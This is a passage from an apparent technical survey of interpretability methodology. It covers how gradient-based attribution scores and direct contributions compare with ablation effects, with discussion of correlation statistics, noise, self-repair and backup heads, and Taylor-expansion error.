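Spearman is useful in interpretability for the same reasons. Influence in an attribution graph has no units, and effects often level off as scores grow, as in example A. Circuit discovery usually keeps the components with the highest scores, so it uses only their order.

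A few very large components can also distort the Pearson correlation. *reward-lens* (2026) compared attribution with patching in reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. For one model and one pair of answers, the Pearson correlation across 64 attention and MLP blocks was 0.42 (p = 0.0005), but the Spearman correlation was only 0.125 (p = 0.33). *reward-lens* attributes such gaps to single extreme components.

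Sometimes, though, only the extreme components matter. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* reports a real case like example B, with a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60. Despite the low Spearman correlation, the gradient scores were useful for choosing heads, because they found most of those with large effects. Their top 50 heads overlapped with the top 50 from patching by 90%, and their top 150 by 91%.

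People often treat Pearson correlation as evidence about the size of effects, even though it ignores scale. For example, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* describes its result as strong agreement in effect magnitude. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues found Pearson correlations above 0.92 in two image classifiers and concluded that they could "almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron". But a correlation of 0.925 leaves 14% of the variance unexplained even after the best possible rescaling. Molchanov and colleagues also squared both the predicted and the measured changes in loss, which hid any errors of sign.

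A low Pearson correlation is just as ambiguous. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in a model that controls robots. Leaving out one type of altered instruction raised the Spearman correlation about 2.5-fold, to 0.25, while the Pearson correlation stayed at about 0.10. The paper concludes that attribution patching still gets the magnitudes wrong, but the Pearson correlation would be 1 if every score were too small by the same factor. The paper also found that the scores underestimated effects more and more in later layers. This is a likelier explanation because no single scaling factor would fit all layers. However, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

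### Noise in scores and effects

On a single prompt, a gradient score and an ablation effect are both exact apart from rounding, so any larger gap between them is an error in the score. Sampling noise appears when researchers average over prompts and use the averages to describe the task as a whole.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much ablation effects and attribution patching scores vary between prompts. They ablated every edge of GPT-2 Small separately on each prompt of the IOI task. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the ablation effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. For attribution patching scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would therefore give a standard error of about 5% of the mean for the ablation effect, and often more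 than 10% for the attribution score. With ten prompts, the standard error would be about 16% for the effect and often more than 32% for the score.

Méloux and colleagues attribute the extra variation in the gradient scores to approximation noise. Noise is probably part of the cause, but the gradient scores also had smaller means than the exact effects, and dividing by a smaller mean makes the same variation look larger. Their ratio therefore doesn't show how much noise the gradient adds.

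Small errors in the averages can still change which edges are included in a circuit, because many edges have similar scores. Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran circuit discovery on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. A low top-$k$ recall may therefore result as much from the choice of prompts as from the score.

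Noise also shrinks correlations, and Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. Define the reliability of a set of measurements as the share of their variance that isn't noise. If the errors in the two sets are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_s R_e},$$

where $R_s$ and $R_e$ are the reliabilities of the scores and the effects. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.90 appears as $0.90 \times \sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.67. The formula is for Pearson, but Spearman's rank correlation shrinks in much the same way.

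To estimate a reliability, one can split the prompts into two random halves, average the effects within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across components. If that correlation is $r_h$, the reliability of the averages over all the prompts is $2r_h/(1+r_h)$. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_s R_e}$ then gives an estimate of the true correlation. This correction fails if the scores and effects come from the same prompts, because an unusual prompt can push both in the same direction and raise the observed correlation. One can instead compute the scores on one half and the effects on the other, using the reliabilities of averages over half the prompts.

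Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, apply the same idea to scores for training examples. The experiment that tests those scores is to retrain the model on part of its data, and the result depends on the random seed. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the data, averaging over $R$ seeds gives

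$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

For a small image classifier, they estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43. The formula then gives an observed correlation that is 48% of the true one with one seed and 77% with five seeds, a common choice. Testing more subsets of the data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Vary and colleagues remove it by estimating the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and subtracting it from the variance of the results. In ablation experiments, prompts correspond to seeds.

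Noise in the effects makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. Independent noise in the scores multiplies the slope by the scores' reliability, $R_s$, so perfectly calibrated scores with $R_s = 0.8$ would have a slope of about 0.8. A researcher could easily mistake this for attenuation.

Errors in the approximation can also push the slope below 1, even on a single prompt. Suppose each score equals the true effect plus an error that is unrelated to the effect and averages zero. The scores aren't too large on average, but the slope is below 1 because the highest scores tend to have positive errors. Regressing the scores on the effects helps distinguish this kind of error from inflated scores, because the error leaves that reverse slope at 1. In example A the reverse slope is 2.9, so the scores are inflated.

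### Selecting the components with the highest scores

Researchers often compute scores for thousands of components and then ablate only the top few. If the scores are noisy, some of those components rank highly only by chance on the prompts used for scoring, and their effects on new prompts will be smaller than predicted.

Suppose 1,000 components have true effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores equal the true effects plus independent noise with the same mean and standard deviation, and both the effects and the noise are normally distributed. The highest score will typically be about 0.46. On average, half of that is noise, so the component's effect on fresh prompts will be about 0.23. The ratio of effect to score is 0.5, even though the scoring method does not overestimate effects on average.

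One can check for this by recomputing the scores of the selected components on the fresh prompts. If the new scores also drop to about 0.23, selection explains the shortfall. If they stay near 0.46 while the effects are 0.23, the scores really are too large. Selecting components by their measured effects creates the opposite bias and makes the scores look too small.

Selection also affects correlations, as a study of reasoning models illustrates. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models ethical dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to edit the residual stream at every token, so that a model given one version of the prompt would make the same next-token predictions as with the other. Each token's edit is a component here. They scored the edits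 by averaging gradients over 16 steps between no edit and the full edit, then set single edits to zero and measured how much less closely the predictions matched.

For each response, Im and colleagues tested the five edits with the largest absolute scores and five others chosen at random. The median Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. The size of the edit alone gave lower correlations, 0.36 and 0.53. The correlations for the scores were also lower when every token was included, in ten responses per model. Im and colleagues suspect this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise has more influence on their order.

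The choice of edits probably also raised the original correlations. Suppose the five top edits all have positive scores and larger effects than the five random ones, but the scores don't predict the order of effects within each group. The expected Spearman correlation would still be 0.76. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore show that edits with high scores tend to have larger effects, but they are weak evidence that the scores predict the order within each group.

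Ten data points also make Spearman slightly too low on average. For normally distributed data, a true rank correlation of 0.70 would come out at about 0.65. Vary and colleagues use an old correction for this. With $M$ independent data points and no ties, an unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{(M+1)\rho - 3\tau}{M-2}.$$

In their tests on a small image classifier, the corrected estimate from 32 random subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one from 96.

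### Restricting the range and pooling layers

A correlation depends on how widely the components vary as well as on the quality of the scores. In example B, dropping the two large components changes Spearman from 0.43 to −1 and Pearson from 0.997 to −0.97. The effect is smaller for a linear relationship with even scatter and a correlation of 0.90. Keeping only components from the middle of the range, so that the standard deviation of the scores halves, lowers the correlation to about 0.72. The calibration slope doesn't change in this case, so it is better than a correlation for comparing studies that tested different sets of components.

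Pooling components from several layers can raise or lower a rank correlation. The table gives Spearman correlations from both pruning papers for the activation times the gradient, the score that Molchanov and colleagues introduced in 2016.

| Network and task | Within layers (average) | All layers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, bird species | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16, flower species | 0.60 | 0.02 |
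| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.97 |

In the VGG-16 networks, the scores ordered feature maps well within a layer but tended to rank the early layers too high. Molchanov and colleagues corrected this by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, which raised the pooled correlations to 0.73 and 0.70. But the rescaled scores no longer have the units of the loss, so they cannot be read as predicted changes in it.

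Pooling the layers of VGG11 raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.97, probably because the layers differed so much in importance that ranking them correctly was nearly enough to produce a high correlation. Pooling can even move two statistics in opposite directions. For the improved score that Molchanov and colleagues proposed in 2019, pooling the layers of VGG11 raised Spearman from 0.974 to 0.999 but lowered Pearson from 0.964 to 0.798. If a study reports only a pooled figure, that figure could therefore reflect differences between layers, within them, or both.

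### Testing random sets of components

So far, each data point has been the ablation of one component. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests sums of scores instead. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it for training data, where each test retrains a model on a random subset of its examples. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use it for removing random parts of a prompt. For components of a network, the steps are:

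1. Draw $m$ random sets of components, $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing the same share of the total.
2. Ablate each set and measure the effect $e(S_j)$.
3. Add up the scores of the components in each set to get its predicted effect.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and measurements:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{e(S_j)\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

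The final figure is usually an average over many prompts or test examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable average.

The LDS tests whether the effects of components add up when they are ablated together, which single ablations can't show. It can therefore be low even if every score is exactly right for its own component. Shah and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each filter of an image classifier separately, then used sums of those effects to predict the effect of ablating a random 5% of the filters together. The correlation (Pearson, in their case) was 0.34, compared with 0.65 for scores fitted to ablations of random sets.

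*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding up attribution scores fails completely. A model succeeds if its training data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, a fair division of the credit gives each group 1/4, so the predicted success of every pair of groups is 1/2. But four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined here because the predictions never vary. In experiments on a task with eight groups of training data, one nonlinear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true outcomes. Reducing the model to one score per group and adding those scores lowered the correlation to 0.39.

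The LDS can't test calibration either, because it can't detect a wrong slope or intercept. Like other correlations, it doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled. Adding a constant to every score also leaves it unchanged, since the sets are all the same size and their sums rise by the same amount. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on random sets of heads and found rank correlations of 0.87–0.94 for zeroing, but they point out that a correlation is not a bound on the error.

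Random sets do have one statistical advantage. Each prediction is a sum of many scores, so no single component dominates, and the sums tend to follow a normal distribution. If predictions and outcomes are jointly normal, the two correlations determine each other:

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}.$$

The Pearson and Spearman correlations then never differ by more than about 0.02, and Vary and colleagues found gaps no larger than that across 220 combinations of dataset, method and sample size. The choice between them makes little difference for sums over random sets but a large one for single components. For the attention heads above, the same formula would predict a Spearman correlation of 0.98, but the measured value is 0.60.

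Cohen-Wang and colleagues pair the LDS with the "top-$k$ drop", the fall in the log-probability of the model's response when they remove the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the prompt. This is a better test for someone who only wants to find the most important parts, because it doesn't depend on how the other parts are ranked.

### What to report together

The best place to start is a scatter plot of effects against scores, with the line $e = s$ for comparison and a different colour for each layer. It would show the shallow curve in example A, the two dominant points in example B, and any layer whose scores are on a different scale. If the values span several orders of magnitude, a second plot on log axes keeps the small components visible.

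Alongside the plot, a study should report a rank correlation to measure agreement in order, a calibration slope and intercept to measure agreement in size, and the mean absolute error in the metric's units, with the error from always predicting zero for comparison. If the slope is well below 1, the slope of the reverse regression helps show whether noise could be responsible. All of these results depend on which components the study tested and how it chose them, so it should report that too.

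Each statistic also needs a confidence interval. The simplest method is to draw a new set of prompts with replacement, recompute every component's average score and effect, then the statistics, and repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Im and colleagues resampled prompts this way for their patching results, and Méloux and colleagues recommend doing it routinely for circuits. The resampling should draw whole prompts, because the effects of different components on one prompt tend to vary together. Treating 1,000 heads on 100 prompts as 100,000 independent measurements would make the interval far too narrow.

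What to resample depends on the claim. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports 95% intervals for the LDS by resampling its 100 random subsets of the training data. Those intervals account for variation in the choice of subsets but not of test examples. For a claim about how well scores predict ablation effects on a task, it makes sense to resample the prompts, because they are the main thing that would differ if someone repeated the study. A slope of 0.36 with an interval of 0.30 to 0.42 would be good evidence that the scores and effects differ in size on that task, while the same slope with an interval of 0.1 to 1.1 would be inconclusive.

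## Direct contributions: why removing a component often changes less than it appears to contribute

The direct contributions of all the components add up to the output metric, apart from a constant. A head with a direct contribution of 2.0 logits accounts for 2.0 logits of the answer's lead in the original run. But ablating the head often lowers the lead by much less than 2.0, because the other components' contributions can change too.

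The gap has an exact formula. From here on, a fall in the metric counts as positive. Let $S$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, so that component $i$ has a direct contribution of $c_i = v_i \cdot d / S$. Zeroing component $k$ changes what later components read, so they write $v_i'$ instead of $v_i$, and the normalisation divides by $S'$ instead of $S$. If $c_i' = v_i' \cdot d / S$ is the new contribution on the old scale, the metric falls by

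$$M - M' = c_k - \sum_{i \neq k} (c_i' - c_i) - \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\sum_{i \neq k} c_i'.$$

The prediction is $c_k$. The middle sum is the extra support from components that changed their output, and the last part comes from the rescaling. When the last two add up to more than zero, the metric falls by less than $c_k$, and researchers call the difference self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct contribution of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3.

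McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this in terms of causal inference. An ablation measures a component's total effect, because everything after the component recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output but later components take the values they would have after the ablation. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, apart from the normalisation. A direct contribution therefore correctly predicts the effect of an ablation in a network whose later layers can't respond to it.

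### The final normalisation

Removing a component can change the number that the normalisation divides by, even if no later component changes its output. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the normalisation divides it by its length, and the metric is the first coordinate of the result. The length is 5, so the metric is 3/5 = 0.60. A component that wrote (1, 0) has a direct contribution of 1/5 = 0.20. Removing it leaves (2, 4), which has a length of 4.47, so the metric becomes 2/4.47 = 0.447. The metric drops by 0.153, only 76% of the direct contribution, because the remaining stream is divided by 4.47 instead of 5.

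Removing a component can also change the metric more than its direct contribution predicts. A component that wrote (1, −2) has the same direct contribution of 0.20, but removing it lengthens the stream to (2, 6) and lowers the metric by 0.284, or 142% of the prediction. A component that wrote (0, 1) has no direct contribution, yet removing it raises the metric from 0.60 to 0.71.

In real models, ablation usually shortens the stream, at least for heads that support the answer. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was highest. The normalisation factor fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. They suggest that the output of a head which strongly supports the next token usually points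 in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Small changes in the normalisation factor matter because they rescale the whole logit. If one token leads another by 10 logits, a 2% change in scale changes that lead by 0.2 logits.

Across several models, the normalisation restores an estimated 30% or so of a head's direct contribution. This figure is rough because the restored share is often extreme on single tokens and was capped between 0% and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that the normalisation restores about 30% of the contribution on every token, or that it restores all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

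### Backup heads and heads that oppose the answer

The first well-known case of self-repair came from the indirect object identification task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the John and Mary example. They found three "name mover" heads that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. These heads had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference, which averaged 3.56. To check whether they had missed any such heads, they replaced the outputs of all three with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

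They then measured every head's direct effect again, with the name movers still ablated. Some heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers". Two other heads, the "negative name movers", had been reducing the model's preference for the right name. After the ablation they reduced it less, and one even began to increase it.

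Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair in GPT-2. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for having backups. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer on 1,209 factual prompts, using activations from 15 other prompts as replacements, and measured the logit of the model's top prediction. In most layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to be larger, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they called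 the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that had been lowering the top prediction's logit also lowered it less. Together these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, which implies a calibration slope of about 0.3.

The compensation was quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of its variance across prompts. Even so, one correction factor per layer may not fix the scores, because the total effect is the small part of the direct effect left after compensation, and it is harder to predict than the compensation itself. If the direct effect explains 92% of the variance in compensation, its correlation with the total effect is about 0.82 when compensation averages 70% of the direct effect, and about 0.35 when it averages 90%.

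Results for single heads on ordinary text are even less regular. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B separately on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar experiments on other models. Ablating many of the late heads had a smaller effect than their direct contributions predicted, but the shortfall varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model's compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the ablation helped. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct contributions, but they showed no clear relation to its ablation effects across tokens, as one would expect if self-repair were nearly complete.

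They also traced some of the repair to single neurons in the last MLP. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Zeroing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons that responded varied by prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

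### How much later components restore in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured each part of the formula above separately, again using indirect object identification. The study zeroed the retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit. It separated the response of "copy-suppression" heads, which lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict, from that of all other heads and MLPs. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions lowered the logit difference by 0.97 less than predicted. Of this shortfall, 0.32 came from the suppression heads opposing the answer less, 0.51 from other components, and the remaining 0.14 (approximately) from the normalisation.

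They then compared six Pythia models, removing heads with a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits in each. They repeated the ablation while holding the suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs. The figures are averages over 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Predicted drop | Measured drop | Measured ÷ predicted | Drop with these responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | −0.08 | 0.728 |
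| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.28 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | −0.04 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.54 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.68 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.68 | 1.018 |

Removing the heads slightly improved the answer in the three smallest models, but caused about two-thirds of the predicted damage in the two largest. A correction factor from a small model would therefore be badly wrong for a large one, even when the task and training data are the same.

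Blocking the backup heads' responses made the drop much larger in every model, which is good evidence that these responses cause most of the shortfall. In the three largest models, the drop exceeded the prediction, probably because Gupta and colleagues chose the backup heads for their helpful responses, so other heads could still change in ways that hurt the answer.

Part of the difference between the models comes from how much suppression an ablation can remove. In Pythia-410M, the suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference, while in Pythia-12B they subtract only 0.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models build up too much support for the answer in their middle layers and then correct it, while large models need less correction. Smaller and larger models in the OPT family differed in the same way. But these results all come from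 template sentences on one task, so they don't show that direct contributions generally predict ablation effects more accurately in large models.

Removing a component with a large contribution can also have little effect in other tasks. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studies heads that help a model answer questions about a long text. Some heads supported the answer while reading the relevant passage, and replacing their outputs with their mean outputs made the answers much worse. Other heads contributed just as much from elsewhere in the text, but ablating them in the same way did no more harm than ablating random heads. One possible explanation is self-repair. Another is that the study graded the wording of the answers, which might not have changed when the right answer's logit fell moderately.

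### Opposition that exists before the ablation

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components always respond to the ablated component in the same way, and that the ablation only reveals this. If so, the term "self-repair" is misleading, because it suggests that the network detects damage and responds to it.

They tested this on models that judge whether a statement is true. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on a true statement to the value on a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of simply removing the neurons. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later units changed roughly in a straight line, whereas backups that switched on only after a failure should stay flat and then jump. Of these 68 units, 52 worked against the original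 neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the units' contributions at other steps fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the heads before them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* supports this with an experiment that turned down GPT-2 Small's main name-copying heads in steps of 25% and measured the effect of ablating each backup head at each step. Ablating a typical backup head caused a drop of 0.047 logits with the main heads intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 with the main heads fully off. The drop grew by almost the same amount at each step, with no sign of a threshold.

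Some opposition may not be specific to the task. Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has a gate that controls how much of its signal passes. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) shows that the usual gates let through a small negative signal when closed, so many neurons subtract a little of the direction they would add with the gate open. Across ten gated models, the next MLP cancelled 15–46% of a vector written to the residual stream, averaged over all directions. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B so that closed gates passed nothing, adjacent layers stopped cancelling each other.

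For an average direction, this alone would make an ablation effect 15–46% smaller than the direct contribution. But directions vary widely, and the MLP amplified between a fifth and a third of them. This mechanism also can't explain the results in GPT-2 and Pythia, whose MLPs have no gates.

These studies also disagree about how much the normalisation explains. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. The difference probably comes from the intervention. Swapping one neuron's activation for its value on a similar statement need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas removing a whole head that strongly supports the answer usually does.

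### Redundancy and effects that don't add up

Self-repair can make single ablations useless for predicting the effects of joint ones. Suppose head P writes 4 logits of support for the right answer, and head Q reads the residual stream and writes the same 4 logits only if they are missing. Ablating either head alone leaves the support unchanged, but ablating both removes all 4 logits.

| Ablated | Metric | Drop | Sum of direct contributions |
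|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. The single-ablation effects are exact, yet their sum is zero, which wrongly implies that both heads can be removed together without effect. The direct contributions predict the joint ablation perfectly, although their prediction is incorrect for removing P alone.

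If the answer needs both heads, the error reverses. Ablating either head alone removes all 4 logits, so the two effects add up to 8, but ablating both can remove only 4. No method that gives each component one number and adds the numbers can match all of these results.

The redundancy in GPT-2 Small is less extreme. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing the main name-copying heads caused a drop of 0.226 logits, and zeroing a typical backup caused one of 0.047. When both were zeroed together, the drop was 0.330, about a fifth more than the sum of the separate drops (0.273). Each backup adds only a little, but the model has several of them.

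Larger hidden redundancies may still exist. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the task and tested whether knocking out the same heads would affect the circuit and the full model equally. The effects were roughly equal for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads such as the name movers. But when they searched for the sets with the largest mismatch, they found some that left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

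### Early components and the reward-model study

Conversely, direct contributions underestimate the effect of removing components whose output matters mainly to later components. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects, even though those layers had almost no direct effect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly reports that skipping a layer in the first half of a model strongly changed the computations in later layers, while skipping one in the second half usually changed them little.

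The heads that detect the repeated "John" are an extreme case, since their direct contribution is exactly zero. They pass on the position of the first "John", which steers the name movers away from it. When Wang and colleagues corrupted this signal in the heads that carry it to the last position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Corrupting it instead at the heads that detect the repetition had an effect at least 88% as large, or about 4 logits.

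*reward-lens* looked for both kinds of error in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model produces a single number, so the direct contribution of each component is its share of that number. The study computed contributions for about 695 pairs of better and worse answers per model. The last MLP was almost always among the largest contributors, appearing in the top ten for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. To measure causal effects, the study replaced each of the 64 attention and MLP blocks with its activations on the worse answer, one at a time. The Spearman correlations between the sizes of the contributions and effects were:

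| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects at the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

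However, each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. The study patched only the first pair in each category, so there are three pairs per model, compared with hundreds for the contributions. If we treat the three pairs as a random sample, a 95% interval for Skywork's mean correlation is about −0.73 to +0.21. The results show that contributions can rank components very badly, but not that the correlation is usually negative.

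*reward-lens* explains the weak effects of late MLPs by redundancy, where other paths compensate when one fails. Redundancy can't explain the weak effect of the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. With the right replacement value, its direct contribution should predict the patching effect well. A more likely explanation is a mismatch between the score and the intervention. For example, the score may include everything the MLP contributes to the reward, while the patch removes only the difference between the two answers.

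The effect of patching the first MLP is also suspiciously large. At 30.31, it is almost five times the average reward gap between better and worse helpfulness answers in Skywork, which was 6.4. The patch probably did more than swap a good answer's content for a bad one's. It put activations from one text into a run on another, so later layers may have received input that made no sense.

### Whether the ablation is the misleading number

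Self-repair is arguably a problem with ablations, not with direct contributions. If a head adds 2.0 logits to an answer and a backup replaces them when the head is ablated, the ablation effect is near zero even though the head contributed to the answer. Rushing and Nanda say that the "true effect" of such a head becomes unclear.

Whether the direct contribution or the ablation effect better reflects a component's role depends partly on what the other components were doing before the ablation. Suppose two heads each write 2.0 logits and have an ablation effect of 0.6. In the first head's case, a later component always responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.4. The head's net effect on the intact run is therefore 0.6, and its direct contribution is misleading. In the second head's case, a backup writes nothing unless the head is ablated, when it adds 1.4. The second head therefore supplied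 the full 2.0 logits in the intact run, and the ablation understates its role. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found both reduced opposition, as in the first case, and increased support, as in the second.

Even in the backup case, the ablation effect correctly describes what happens without the head. Someone who wants to prune or edit the model needs that number, and a score of 2.0 predicts it poorly. The direct contribution is needed to identify which component produced the answer. For such questions, McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causation, which philosophers developed partly for cases where a backup cause would have produced the same result.

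A more serious version of the objection is that ablations create the responses they measure by giving later layers abnormal input. Ahmad and colleagues point out that researchers rarely control how far an ablation moves an activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, each 1 unit from a neutral value of 4. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 4 units below neutral, which signals "false" four times as strongly as a false statement does. The ablation would therefore damage the verdict on true statements and strengthen it on false ones.

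But abnormal input can't be the whole explanation, since compensation also follows milder damage. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with only 4 bits of precision, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads still worked, but their direct contributions fell by 1.70 logits in total, while the logit difference fell by only 0.54. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared real ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated blocks had computed. It found that compensation depended on what the blocks had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

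If researchers freeze every later component and the normalisation during the ablation, the measured effect equals the direct contribution by definition, so the match doesn't test the score. Freezing only some components is more informative, because it shows which responses account for the gap between the direct contribution and the ordinary ablation effect.

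## Gradient scores: why a linear estimate misjudges a full ablation

Unlike direct contributions, gradient scores include the responses of later components, but only their responses to a very small change. If a later head always cancels 70% of what an earlier head writes, the gradient accounts for it. The errors in attribution patching come from responses that are not proportional to the size of the change, such as that of a backup head that responds only once most of the signal is gone, which the gradient misses.

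### The size and direction of the error

Recall that $F(t)$ is the metric after a component's activation moves a fraction $t$ of the way to its replacement value. From here on, a rise in the metric counts as positive again. The realised effect is the average slope of $F$ between 0 and 1, and the score is the slope at the start, so their ratio is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\Delta_{\text{grad}}} = \frac{\text{average slope}}{\text{starting slope}}.$$

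The effect is smaller than the score predicts (attenuation) if $F$ flattens out along the way, and larger (underprediction) if $F$ gets steeper. If $F$ reverses direction, the score may have the wrong sign.

A Taylor expansion gives the gap itself:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta_{\text{grad}} = \tfrac12 F''(0) + R = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + R.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the curvature of the metric in the direction of the patch, and the remainder $R$ covers any change in that curvature along the way. Zhang and Wang show that $R$ is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ bounds how fast the curvature can change.

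As long as the remainder is small, the ratio of effect to score is about $1 + c$, where $c$ is half the curvature divided by the score.

| Value of $c$ | Effect ÷ score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Above 1 | Underprediction |
| Between −1 and 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Attenuation |
| Below −1 | Below 0 | Wrong sign |

Doubling the size of the patch doubles the score but quadruples the curvature term, so $c$ doubles. A score that is 10% off for a small change will be about 50% off for a change five times as large. This fits the steering results of Guo and colleagues, whose predictions were almost perfect for tiny steps but often badly wrong for large ones.

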